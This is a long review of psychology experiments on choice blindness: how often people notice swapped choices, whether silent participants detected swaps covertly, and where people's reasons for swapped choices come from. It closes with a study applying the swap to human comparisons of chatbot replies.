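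In all of these experiments, the researchers gave participants a reason to care about their answers, by promising a gift or mentioning the headmaster. Opinions that people already hold may be different. Argentine voters, for instance, were better at spotting altered answers on the topics that defined their own political camp. But a personal subject does not guarantee detection, since Sauerland and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people overlooked changes to their reports of their own rule-breaking. People also miss swaps in financial decisions. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), 100 people of mixed age and education detected at most 37.2% of the swaps made to their choices. Participants' financial sophistication and the complexity of the decision both helped predict whether they noticed.

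### Whether people forget their original answer

People might accept a false answer because it has replaced the real one in their memory. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people, mostly psychology students, to rate how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, from 1 to 10. The computer then showed each face again with its rating, and for ten of the faces it asked for written reasons. On three of those ten, it had moved the rating by three points, raising low ratings and lowering high ones. Participants detected 107 of the 264 changes, or 40.5%. (The abstract gives roughly this figure as the share they missed, which is a mistake.)

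After some personality questionnaires, the researchers revealed that they had altered some of the ratings and asked participants to recall their original ones. Participants repeated the false rating in only 2.7% of cases, which suggests that the false ratings had not replaced the real ones in memory. They recalled about 46% of their ratings exactly, whether or not the computer had altered them. For the faces whose ratings had been altered, 84.5% of their answers were within one point of the original. People who had missed a change recalled the original rating exactly 42.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who had caught one, a difference that could be due to chance.

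Recalled ratings of the altered faces shifted slightly towards the false ratings. They differed from the original ratings by 0.53 points on average, compared with 0.27 for unaltered faces. Sagana and colleagues could not rule out that some participants rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, though in other experiments people's fresh judgements have shifted towards the swapped answer, which happened very little here.

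Most people who accepted a false rating could still come close to the true one a few minutes later, once they had a reason to try. Strictly speaking, this shows that memory loss is not *necessary* for choice blindness, whereas the paper's title says it is not sufficient. The participants seem not to have compared the number on the screen with the one they remembered. A person does need to have registered the choice, as *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), an experiment that measured participants' pupils, points out, but can still fail to use that memory.

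### Repeated swaps

People get somewhat better at detecting changes as an experiment goes on. In the memory experiment, they caught 35.2% of the first changes, 39.8% of the second and 46.6% of the third.

Detections also cluster in particular people. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya and colleagues report an experiment in Singapore in which a computer swapped five faces for each of 32 participants. The participants caught 27 of the 160 swaps (16.9%) at the time. If everyone had had a 16.9% chance of catching each swap, about 60% of them would have caught at least one. Instead, 12 participants (37.5%) made all 27 detections. This pattern could arise because people become watchful after a first detection, or because of lasting differences between people.

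### Who shows the false result

Participants may notice a swap and assume they made the mistake themselves, particularly if the experimenter looks competent. Marchant and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which a computer swapped faces on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of 15 trials. Participants explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", or one that read "I chose the other card".

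In the first experiment, with 77 students, a fake Windows error interrupted the task between the eighth and ninth trials for everyone except a control group. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it, and either acted self-assured or admitted that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors. Before this, between 11% and 15% of each group had detected the first swap. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the detection button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the last swap, the detection rate among those who had met the incompetent researcher (30%) was about the same as in the control group (29%).

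In the second experiment, the same actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Five of the 20 people who heard the criticism caught the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. The gap closed again over the next two swaps. The third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the researchers seem experienced or inexperienced. People who read the unflattering message again caught more of the first swaps, but the difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction.

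Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense that something is wrong, and that people report it only once that sense is strong enough. A weaker sense is enough if they already expect mistakes. In the second and third experiments, people with a low opinion of the researchers also clicked the detection button slightly more often when nothing had changed (2.9% against 0.4%, and 3.9% against 2.4%), so they may have been quicker to blame the computer rather than better at noticing swaps.

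An explicit warning does not seem to make people more likely to notice a swap. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, had 119 people make eyewitness identifications, swapped two of each person's decisions, and warned some of them that errors might occur. The warning led people to report swaps sooner, but did not increase the share they detected.

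Remington and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, examined whether social pressure keeps people from reporting swaps. Earlier research had found that autistic people conform less to other people's opinions, so if people stay quiet about swaps out of politeness, autistic participants should report more of them. The researchers compared 18 autistic adults with 32 non-autistic ones. (The abstract gives 16 and 21, but the statistical tests match the larger numbers.) A computer swapped five of 25 faces, and participants ticked their reasons from a list that included "I did not intend to choose this face", an option the researcher had pointed out in advance. Neither group detected more than two of the five swaps on average, and their scores did not differ significantly.

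Remington and colleagues go too far in concluding that choice blindness is a failure of introspection and not a response to social demands. They acknowledge that both groups detected so few swaps that a difference might not have shown, and the autistic group was small. Ticking a box on a laptop also involves little social pressure, so the autistic participants had little to resist. Questionnaire results are consistent with their conclusion, though. Among the German pupils, the need for other people's approval was not significantly related to detection, and Marchant and colleagues report that compliance has consistently failed to explain it.

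Two comparisons give conflicting results on whether people notice more swaps when a computer, rather than a person, shows them the false result. American voters corrected 12% of their altered answers when face to face with an experimenter and 41% online. But the German pupils, who used a computer, caught far fewer swaps than the younger children who dealt with an experimenter. Each comparison also involved different instructions or materials, so neither isolates the effect of the computer.

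### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table shows detection rates from eight sets of trials. Where it gives two figures, the first covers only what people reported at the time.

| Study | What the researchers swapped | Participants and swaps | Detected | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2005 face study | faces on cards | 118 people, 3 each | 13%; 26% | swaps; the second figure adds later reports |
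| Hall and colleagues | jam and tea | 177 shoppers, 1 each | 14%; 33% | swaps; the second figure adds later reports and remarks about a changed taste or smell |
| Taya and colleagues | faces on a computer | 32 people, 5 each | 17%; 75% | swaps; the second figure is the share of *people* who reported a problem at any point |
| Sagana and colleagues | ratings of faces | 88 people, 3 each | 41% | swaps, at the time only |
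| Sauerland and colleagues | school chairs | 87 pupils aged 11–16, 1 each | 10%; 56% | swaps; the second figure adds later reports |
| Sauerland and colleagues | toys | 117 children aged 7–10, 2 each | 51–63%; 53–73% | swaps, by age group and question; the second range adds later reports |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | eyewitness identifications | 119 people, 2 each | 19%; 61% | swaps; the second figure adds later reports |
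| Somerville and McGowan | chocolates | children aged 8–12 | 80–90% | children who noticed |

The fourth column doesn't reliably rank the materials, because detection rates depend on what is counted. In the eyewitness experiment, participants caught 19% of the swaps at the time, or 61% if later reports count. Of the participants, 94% eventually caught at least one of their two swaps. The 19% figure makes eyewitness decisions look nearly as easy to swap as strangers' faces, while the 94% figure makes them look almost impossible to swap unnoticed.

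Later questions can also prompt people to say they noticed a swap. The researchers told the German pupils that one of two groups had seen altered choices, and asked which group they thought they had been in. Those who said they had seen altered choices then had to name the altered pairs. The detection rate rose from 10% to 56%. As in the 2005 interviews, some of the extra reports may have been hindsight or lucky guesses.

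Researchers disagree on whether correcting an answer counts as detecting a swap. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers moved three of each participant's questionnaire answers by more than half the length of the scale, and the 54 participants corrected 61% of the altered answers. In the moral survey, these corrections would have counted as concurrent detection. In this experiment, the researchers counted people as detectors only if they suspected that someone had tampered with their answers. Three people suspected this at the time and five more did later, for a total of 15% of the group. The others who corrected an answer said they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line.

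Counting only the swaps that people report at the time removes some of these differences, but not all, because the studies also differed in how people could report a swap. A shopper had to interrupt two strangers to say that her jam was wrong, a pupil had to write it on a sheet of paper, and Marchant's students could press a button.

### Where acceptance is common and where it is rare

People most often accept a swap when the options are similar, when they have only just seen them, or when they have little reason to prefer one, as is typical with strangers' faces and unlabelled jams. They catch many more swaps when they know the material well, and somewhat more when they hold a strong view of it. The evidence for familiarity depends heavily on tests with chocolate, which children both know and love, so it is hard to say whether they notice because they know it or because they love it. The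 evidence for importance is weaker, because raising the stakes during an experiment has rarely helped people notice.

Several results do not fit the idea that weak preferences are the main cause of choice blindness. People missed most of the swaps in their financial decisions, although money matters to nearly everyone. Participants objected at the time to fewer than one in five changes to their eyewitness decisions. The children aged 7 to 10 caught more than half of the swaps between plastic toys they had little stake in. When Remington and colleagues showed some of the face pairs a second time, the autistic participants changed their minds more often than the others, yet they had detected about as many swaps. If weak preferences were the main cause, they should have detected fewer.

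Most of these experiments changed one or two factors at a time, and they used different materials and ways of counting detections. Hall and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they next wanted to vary price, labels, similarity and the shopper's trust within a single jam experiment. This could show whether familiarity still matters when people can easily tell the options apart, and whether paying shoppers take more notice of what is in the jar.

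## Do people who say nothing really fail to notice?

Researchers can count how often people report a swap, but they have usually had to infer that people missed the rest. Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing, which is called covert detection. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, Pablo Grassi and colleagues at the University of Tübingen presented evidence that, in a computer task with colour photographs, participants noticed most of the swaps they did not report. Their results with black-and-white faces are much less clear, and they did not test card tricks, jam jars or paper surveys.

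### Reasons to keep quiet

A person who notices that she has been given the wrong face may have ordinary reasons to say nothing. She may not want to tell an experimenter that he has made a mistake, let alone that he is tricking her. She may think the mistake is hers, since it is easy to press the wrong key or misremember which of two strangers she picked. If she liked both faces about equally, she may not care which one she gets. She may also assume that the wrong face is part of the task and that the researchers want to hear what she says about it. In all these cases she takes the picture and gives a reason, just as she would if she had missed the swap.

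In choice blindness experiments, researchers cannot ask participants to watch for errors without revealing the trick. Anyone who notices an error has to interrupt the procedure unprompted, which makes it easy to say nothing.

These reasons differ in how well the person remembers her choice. Someone who thinks the wrong face is part of the task still remembers which one she chose, but a person who thinks she pointed to it by mistake has noticed a mismatch and may no longer be sure which face she wanted. If she then decides that she must have picked this one, it is hard to say whether she detected the swap.

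### The Lund group's answer

The Lund researchers' oldest argument is that silent participants could hardly have faked their confidence and surprise in the interview. The argument is strong against deliberate concealment but weaker against the possibility that they doubted themselves. A person who briefly wondered whether she had picked the other face, then let it go, could honestly say she had noticed nothing and be astonished to hear of a trick.

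The group also cites the questionnaire studies that found no link between choice blindness and a wish for approval. Grassi and colleagues call those results mixed, and a questionnaire about general character is a weak test of what someone will do in one odd situation.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a more informative experiment in *The right face at the wrong place*. They showed 80 people 38 pairs of faces on a screen, each pair for three seconds, then covered the faces with the backs of playing cards. Participants dragged the mouse cursor to the face they preferred, saw it again, and clicked on the facial feature that had mattered most. They could also click a button that read "I actually prefer the other face". They clicked this button 1.6% of the time when the computer had not altered the trial.

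On some trials the computer swapped the faces while they were covered, and people accepted 77% of these swaps. On others it forced the cursor off course onto the face they didn't want, and they accepted only 27% of these results. The participants were evidently willing to use the button, so it is hard to attribute the 77% to politeness. Self-doubt could still explain some of the difference, because people can blame the wrong face on a cursor that veers off, but after a smooth movement they may think they made the mistake themselves.

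In other trials, the computer forced the cursor to the wrong position and then showed the face the person had actually chosen. People rejected it 59% of the time, and were very confident when they did. Neither politeness nor indifference would lead people to reject the face they had just chosen. They seem to have judged by where the cursor went, and to have remembered the face too poorly to correct the mistake. This is the best evidence from Lund that people sometimes lose track of which face they picked, at least when they have seen both for only three seconds.

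A simpler way to rule out politeness is to ask participants to report swaps. Vogel, Johansson and Hall (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, told participants to look for false results, and people still accepted some faces they had not chosen. In his doctoral thesis, Vogel concludes that choice blindness can arise without deception. This result went against the 2005 team's expectation. It shows that people can miss a swap even when asked to report it, but it doesn't show how many of the participants who said nothing in an ordinary experiment had missed theirs.

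### The Tübingen experiments

Grassi and colleagues set out to count covert detections directly. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs, each pair for three seconds. For each pair, they pressed a key to choose the photograph they thought had received the higher rating in a photography competition. This meant guessing other people's taste, though participants probably drew on their own. After each choice, they looked at a cross for two and a half seconds and then saw a single photograph for five seconds. On eight of the 30 trials, it was the one they had rejected. They then had to explain aloud why they had chosen it, with an experimenter in the room.

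After the last pair, the researchers asked the participant whether she had noticed anything special about the experiment. They then revealed the swaps and asked how many she had noticed, whether she had mentioned them, and if not, why not. Finally, they gave her a surprise test, asking her to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet that showed all 30 in a new order.

The second experiment followed the same plan with 23 new people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, chosen to resemble the material used in earlier studies. Participants saw each pair for five seconds and picked the more attractive face.

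| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 185 (56.4%) | 110 (59.8%) |
| Not reported at once | 138 | 68 |
| Unreported swaps marked on the sheet later | 115 (83.3%) | 20 (29.4%) |
| Reported swaps marked on the sheet later | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked | 3.3% | 8.7% |

(The rows for reported and unreported swaps leave out five trials in the first experiment and six in the second, in which the participant's remarks were too vague to classify. One passage of the paper gives 135 unreported swaps in the first experiment, but the 115 that people marked later and the 23 that they never identified add up to 138.)

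Participants spoke up about equally often in the two experiments, but afterwards they could identify many more of the unreported swaps with the photographs than with the faces. With the photographs, they marked unreported swaps nearly as often as reported ones. The ten people who never mentioned a swap during that experiment still marked an average of 6.7 out of eight. With the faces, participants marked fewer than a third of the unreported swaps.

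### Correcting for guesses

Some of the marks on the sheet must be lucky guesses, because participants also marked pairs that nobody had swapped. The simplest correction assumes that a person recognises a share *p* of the unreported swaps and guesses at the rest, marking them as often as she marks unswapped pairs. If *h* is the share of unreported swaps she marks (the hit rate) and *f* is the share of unswapped pairs she marks (the false-alarm rate), then *h* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives:

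*p* = (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For the photographs, this is (0.833 − 0.033)/0.967, or about 83%. For the faces, it is (0.294 − 0.087)/0.913, or about 23%.

Grassi and colleagues do not make this correction. They pool the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of unreported swaps (135 of 206) were covert detections. Two thirds of those swaps came from the experiment with photographs, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that experiment. It describes neither experiment well and is a misleading guide to the older studies, most of which used faces.

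The 23% for faces is a rough estimate that could be too low or too high. It could be too low because people forget faces quickly, and participants marked only about half of the swaps they had reported out loud a few minutes earlier. If they forgot the swaps they had silently noticed at the same rate, the true share would be (0.294 − 0.087)/(0.527 − 0.087), or about 47%. It could be too high because the false-alarm rate covers all 22 unswapped pairs, and participants had explained their choice on only eight of these. A person looking for swapped pairs might consider only the ones she remembered explaining. If every wrong mark fell on those eight, the false-alarm rate would be 24% and the corrected share about 7%. The face experiment is therefore consistent with anything from a little covert detection to a lot. The same adjustments make little difference for the photographs, where the share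 stays above 80%.

The paper also gives a larger figure, stating that up to 80% of participants withheld reports of swaps they had detected. This is the share of *people* in the first experiment (33 of 41) who left at least one of their eight swaps unreported, so it includes anyone who reported seven but not the eighth.

### What silent participants said afterwards

Some of the marks on the sheet may have come from hindsight, like some of the late reports in earlier studies. A participant might remember talking about a picture of a harbour, see it next to one she likes better, and conclude that someone had switched them. She might also have caught on at the fifth swap and only then realised what had happened at the first. Only ten people reported the first swap in the photograph experiment, while 31 marked it later, and some of the other 21 may have worked it out this way.

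The answers people gave before they learned of the trick are harder to dismiss. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 described the swaps, only four did not mention them, and seven had no recorded answer. Three of the four had already reported at least one swap during the experiment. In the 2005 face study, a similar question would have added only one detection.

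Participants then chose their reasons for keeping quiet from a list, and could tick more than one. Of 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven that something had gone wrong with the experiment. Of the ten who never reported a swap, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of these ten was visibly startled by the first two swaps, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", before calmly giving reasons for choosing the picture in front of her.

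Eight of the ten also said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. By their own account, they knew they had not chosen it, so they were not confabulating, which requires believing the reasons you give. They were doing what they thought the researchers had asked them to do.

After learning about the swaps, all 41 participants said they had noticed or suspected them. The question may have encouraged them to say yes, since it is more flattering to have seen through a trick than to have fallen for it. But they also estimated how many swaps there had been (7.1 on average, when the true number was eight) and how many they had reported, and both estimates were close. People who were only trying to save face would probably have been less accurate.

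These general questions are less informative for the faces. Everyone who answered said afterwards that they had noticed the swaps, but this was almost inevitable, since all but one of the 23 had reported at least one aloud. Their answers don't show whether they had noticed the particular swaps they let pass. Before the reveal, only 11 of 20 mentioned the swaps, so at least eight people who had complained about a wrong face during the experiment didn't bring it up a few minutes later. An open question at the end clearly misses much of what people have noticed, which weakens one of the older reasons for believing that silent participants were unaware.

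### What the pupils add

Pupils widen when a person is aroused or surprised, whether or not the person decides to report anything. Grassi and colleagues therefore measured participants' pupils during the five seconds when the picture was on the screen, before anyone spoke. They matched the pictures for brightness and contrast, since pupils also react to light. They reasoned that if silent participants had missed the swaps, their pupils should have responded as they did on ordinary trials.

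In both experiments, participants' pupils grew larger on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers could use pupil size alone to tell swapped trials from unswapped ones 65.5% of the time with photographs and 60.8% with faces, which is better than chance but far from reliable. They could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones, guessing correctly 51.4% of the time with photographs and 45.9% with faces.

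Grassi and colleagues conclude that people were surprised by the swaps they kept quiet about. This fits the photograph results, but only because other evidence already suggests that people had noticed those swaps. Swaps that people neither reported nor marked later could have tested whether pupil widening shows that someone noticed, but the results for these swaps conflict. With photographs, pupils did not clearly widen, but there were only 16 usable trials from 11 people. With faces, pupils widened about as much as they did for swaps that people reported aloud. Either participants had noticed these face swaps and forgotten them within minutes, or pupils can react to a swap that the person is not aware of.

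In his doctoral thesis at Lund, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) had used pupil size to argue for the opposite conclusion. He and his colleagues had 76 people choose between faces on a computer, alone, with eight swaps in 36 trials. Participants explained each choice by clicking on one of six facial features, or on a seventh option to indicate that they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they did, they responded faster, looked less at the face and more at the list of options, and had wider pupils than when they didn't. Undetected swaps resembled ordinary trials in many respects. Pärnamets took this as evidence that people were not simply hiding what they had noticed, whether from embarrassment or to avoid the discomfort of admitting they had ended up with the wrong face.

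In 2023, the same five researchers posted a paper under almost the same title. According to Grassi and colleagues, it reports that pupils also widened when people accepted a swap, though less than when they reported one. The Lund researchers suggested that the extra dilation reflected mental effort and that participants were unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues object that the study had no memory test, so the unreported swaps probably included some that people had missed and some they had noticed but not reported. They add that people responded more slowly when they accepted a swap than on ordinary trials, and were less confident than when they corrected one, so they may have half suspected something.

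The Lund data would be explained well if some of the people who said nothing had noticed the swap and others hadn't. Their average pupil size would then be larger than on ordinary trials and smaller than on reported swaps, which is what the 2023 paper found. But we would also expect slow responses and low confidence from someone struggling to explain a choice that doesn't feel right, without knowing why. Surprise and effort both widen the pupil, so pupil size alone cannot show which of them occurred.

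Another complication in both laboratories' experiments is that participants see the picture they rejected on swapped trials and the one they chose on ordinary trials. They may have looked at the rejected picture for less time, or liked it less, and either could affect their pupils even if they had no idea that anything was wrong. A better comparison would include trials on which people see the rejected picture labelled as the one they rejected.

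### From the computer to the card trick

Several features of Grassi and colleagues' experiments make covert detection more likely on computers, although they reasonably see no compelling reason why it should occur only there. A participant with a keyboard can blame a mismatch on a slip of the finger or a fault in the program, and these were the explanations people gave. A woman who points at a card and watches the experimenter slide it across the table has neither explanation. To trust her memory, she would have to believe that the picture had changed in his hands. Grassi and colleagues suggest that she may notice the mismatch but rationally conclude instead that she misremembered.

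The Tübingen participants also saw eight swaps each, compared with three in the 2005 study, and had five seconds to look at the picture before they could speak. Both would help people become suspicious. Participants became more likely to report a wrong picture after they had seen the first few, and some said they had been waiting until they were sure.

After the 2005 experiment, many participants still denied noticing anything even after hearing how the trick worked. Forgettable faces could explain why they failed to pick out the right pairs, but not why they denied noticing any swap, since a person can forget which face was wrong and still remember that one was. They may still have doubted themselves, had a faint suspicion that they forgot before the interview, or let social expectations affect their answers. Marchant and colleagues argue that participants assume by default that a laboratory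 doesn't make mistakes, and that this belief may either make a swap seem less likely or make participants more reluctant to report one. Their experiments could not separate the two effects, and only the second would mean that participants kept quiet about something they had noticed.

### Where "blindness" is the right word

"Blindness" is mostly the wrong word for what happened with colour photographs on a computer. Participants failed to report 138 swaps at the time, but the evidence suggests they had noticed the large majority of these swaps. A count based only on what they said during the experiment would have put blindness at over 40% of swaps.

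When people choose between strangers' faces on a screen, "blindness" describes some trials but not others. The Tübingen experiment makes it likely that people notice some of the swaps they accept. The Lund cursor experiment makes it equally likely that they often have no usable memory of which face they chose. How often each happens is unknown, and probably depends on how long people see the faces and how similar the faces are.

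For the card trick and the supermarket jam and tea, the main evidence is still the participants' denials, which make it probable that many people missed the swap. No one has used the Tübingen methods to measure covert detection in these settings. The 87% of swaps that went unreported in 2005 is best read as an upper limit on how many went unnoticed.

Politeness is a poor explanation for silence in the surveys. A participant who saw the wrong answer on her sheet could say she had misread the question, as many people did in the Swedish moral survey, without accusing anyone. If she noticed the change but didn't object, she had to defend aloud a view she rejected, on a subject such as surveillance or immigration. Some people may have done this because they thought it was an exercise. But neither the Swedish nor the Argentine researchers asked silent participants why they had said nothing and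 then gave them a list of their answers and asked which ones someone had changed.

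## Where do the reasons for a swapped choice come from?

People who accept a swapped choice rarely struggle to explain it. They may describe the option in front of them, remember something about the one they really chose, or name a quality that people generally like. The Lund group compared the reasons people gave after a swap with those they gave on ordinary trials, and found almost no difference. People may therefore also invent the reasons for their real choices, but the comparison is too weak to establish that.

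### Three sources of a reason

Some reasons come from the swapped item in front of the person, and these are the easiest to recognise. For example, people cited earrings when the face they had chosen wore none. Other reasons come from memory of the original choice, as when people mentioned a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman.

People can also fall back on a general idea of what makes a face attractive. In the 2006 study by Johansson and colleagues, someone explaining a swapped choice said the eyes were big and beautiful and added that "it is often the eyes people look at". That explanation could apply to almost any face. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their own choices by drawing on general ideas like this.

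A single answer can draw on more than one source. Another participant in the same study said after a swap that "the other one had a more pointy chin". The face no longer in view was the one the participant had actually chosen. If it did have the more pointy chin, the participant remembered it accurately but used that memory as a reason against it.

Most reasons are too general to trace to one face. For the 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues asked three raters whether each reason referred to something that set one of the two faces apart, and counted it only if all three agreed. They then arranged the reasons for swapped choices on a rough scale from confabulation to truth. Only the reasons at the two ends can be classified with confidence, because each fits just one of the faces. The reasons in between mention things every face has, such as a nose or a personality. The researchers labelled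 some of these "confabulation" as well, although they could not tell which face the reasons described.

### How the Lund group compared the reasons

In the 2005 study, the researchers expected explanations of swapped choices to be shorter, vaguer, less emotional and less certain, with more nervous laughter. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found none of these differences. The explanations averaged 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores for emotion, detail and certainty were also similar. They lay near the middle of a five-point scale, so the similarity was not due to everyone being bored and giving flat answers.

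The one difference the raters found was that people commented on their own choice more often after a swap, typically by questioning their motives. Such comments appeared in only 5% of the explanations of swapped choices, but they are what one would expect from someone who faintly suspected that something was wrong.

For their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues also collected longer explanations. Some participants gave brief answers, averaging 20 words. With others, the experimenter nodded, said "yes, yes" and asked what else they had thought of, for up to a minute, which produced answers averaging 97 words. After removing detected swaps and unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

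They then counted words and other features that might distinguish the two. These included expressions of doubt ("perhaps", "I suppose"), silences of more than half a second, and signs of mental effort such as shorter words or a smaller vocabulary. They also borrowed measures from research on lying, which had found that liars say "I" less often. The table gives some results for the longer answers, as a percentage of all words spoken.

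| Type of word | Real choices | Swapped choices |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of doubt | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Nouns | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Negative adjectives | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Only the differences in nouns and positive adjectives were statistically significant, and only in the longer answers. Both are plausible, since people might find less to describe and less to praise in a face they had liked less. But the researchers made about 50 comparisons, so two or three differences of this size would be expected by chance. They acknowledge that neither difference would remain significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons.

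They found neither difference when they went back to the 2005 explanations. This is weak evidence against the differences, because those explanations were only a few words long and the short answers in the new study had not shown them either.

The group also used a technique called latent semantic analysis to compare the meanings of the explanations. A computer processes a large collection of text (here, a million words of Swedish) and assigns each word a position in a mathematical space, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Each explanation's position is the average of its words' positions. The researchers measured the distance between the average positions of explanations for real and swapped choices, then compared it with the distances they got by shuffling the explanations at random 200 times.

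Johansson reports in his thesis that this analysis found no difference between real and swapped choices, but a large one between men and women. Word counts also differed between the sexes in more than 20 ways. The methods could therefore detect differences in how people talked about the faces, and the researchers had expected the swaps to produce huge differences.

### Why similar wording proves little

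In 2005, Johansson and colleagues considered a radical reading of their results, in which "confabulation could be seen to be the norm" and anyone who thinks an explanation is truthful has to argue that it is. If people describe a false choice just as they describe a real one, perhaps they produce both descriptions in the same way. Johansson makes a similar suggestion in his thesis.

But different processes can lead to the same words. Someone who remembers liking a woman's eyes and someone who has just noticed them may both say "she has nice eyes". Word counts are also of limited use in detecting lies. As Johansson and colleagues point out, software that uses similar measures to tell lies from truth is right only about 60–65% of the time, and untrained people do no better than chance. Liars know they are making something up. People who do so sincerely, with no story to keep straight and no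 fear of being caught, may show even fewer signs of it.

The researchers also left every detected swap out of the comparison. They had good reason to do this, but it made puzzled or halting answers more likely to drop out of the swapped group, so the remaining answers would tend to sound more like explanations of unswapped choices.

Some of the remaining explanations may have been true memories of the original choice, which would make them resemble explanations of real choices. The researchers considered whether participants had described their original reasons for both real and swapped choices, but found this "strained" because so many of the explanations matched the face on the card. That is a fair objection to the idea that everyone was remembering, but it doesn't rule out that some people were.

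Even if people explain real and swapped choices in the same way, their reasons for real choices could still be right. Suppose a woman picks a face because she likes round faces. When asked why, she looks at the card in her hand and says she likes how round the face is. Her reason is true, but she may have taken it from the picture without remembering anything about her decision. If the card had been swapped, doing the same thing would have given her a false reason. A shared process would make true explanations weaker evidence of introspection than they seem, because people could give them just by looking at the picture.

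### Moore and Haggard's objection

The 2006 paper appeared with a commentary by James Moore and Patrick Haggard (2006), psychologists at University College London who studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. They found the similarity between the two kinds of explanation "particularly telling" and agreed that people had confabulated, but doubted that people generally do so when they introspect.

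They argued that in their own field, people mostly go wrong when the usual information is ambiguous or damaged. They described a patient with brain damage who peeled and ate an apple that the examiner had left on the desk. He admitted that the apple was probably the examiner's and that he had just finished eating. Asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here." In healthy people, the feeling of control seems to have a real basis. When surgeons applied a weak electric current to a brain area involved in preparing movements, patients reported an urge to move before they had moved, so they could not have invented the urge to explain a movement.

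Moore and Haggard put choice blindness among the abnormal cases. After a trivial choice between faces, the experimenter gives the participant one she did not choose. She can accept that she pointed at one face and got another, but it is easier to find a reason for liking the one she has. Moore and Haggard also suspected that some people noticed the swap and did not want to say so.

Hall and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people's introspections about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulated. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the two sets of explanations, because these might have helped researchers recognise confabulation elsewhere. They also rejected the criticism that their task was artificial, writing that people judge faces every day, whereas experiments on agency had people stare at a revolving clock hand and report when they felt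 the urge to move a finger.

Later experiments have tested both of Moore and Haggard's suspicions. They had said that a demonstration with moral issues would convincingly answer the charge of triviality, and the Swedish moral survey provided one in 2012. They were at least partly right to suspect that participants notice swaps without reporting them, since the Tübingen participants had noticed most of the swapped colour photographs they did not report.

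The most useful part of their commentary is the distinction between knowing what one did and knowing why. A man who buys flowers knows that he is buying them. To explain why, he uses the same kind of reasoning he would use to conclude that a tree fell because lightning struck it. On this view, people can often be wrong about their reasons and still reliably know what they did.

### Reasons for preferring a chatbot's reply

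Faces make it hard to tell where a reason came from, because most faces share most features. Two pieces of text can differ much more clearly. Companies that train chatbots pay people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on this task with 50 people recruited online. (The paper is a preprint by a single author, and also includes tests of language models.)

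Each participant compared 20 pairs of replies. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one reply under a heading that said the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked for a written reason. Four of these pages showed the reply the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other reply, or the letter that had identified it.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu then had language models compare every reason with both replies to see which reply it described.

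| What the reason described | Number of reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reply on the page | 42 (21%) | praise for a clear list of steps, which only this reply contained |
| The reply originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | praise for details about what Columbus wanted to do, which only this reply contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
| The participant objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

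In one case, a participant chose a reply explaining that people may have come to associate the devil with the planet Venus, the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected reply, which stated that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate and repeated the claim about brightness. This reason must have come from the text on the page.

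Such cases were a minority. Of the 182 reasons people gave without objecting, 23% described the wrong reply, while 38% described the one they had actually chosen. Wu interprets the second group as evidence of "implicit detection", but a simpler explanation is that a person who has just compared two replies already knows what she liked about one of them, and may type this without rereading the page. In that case she has not detected the swap even implicitly, and her reason is true. The Lund group found this explanation strained for faces, but it is quite plausible for text, because rereading a reply takes longer than looking at a face.

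The exact proportions are uncertain. Wu checked the language models' decisions by hand, but a second round of checking covered only the reasons already traced to the reply on the page. That round could only lower the number of such reasons, and it moved 13 of them elsewhere. Wu also applied the method only to swapped trials. On ordinary trials, any reason traced to the rejected reply would probably be a mistake, so including those trials would have shown how often the method goes wrong.

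The 9% figure also has problems. Wu counted a swap as undetected if the participant only complained that the reply on the page was poor, but some of these people may have noticed the swap. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also had no second reply to compare, so they had less chance of noticing a swap than they would on a professional platform that keeps both replies on the screen.

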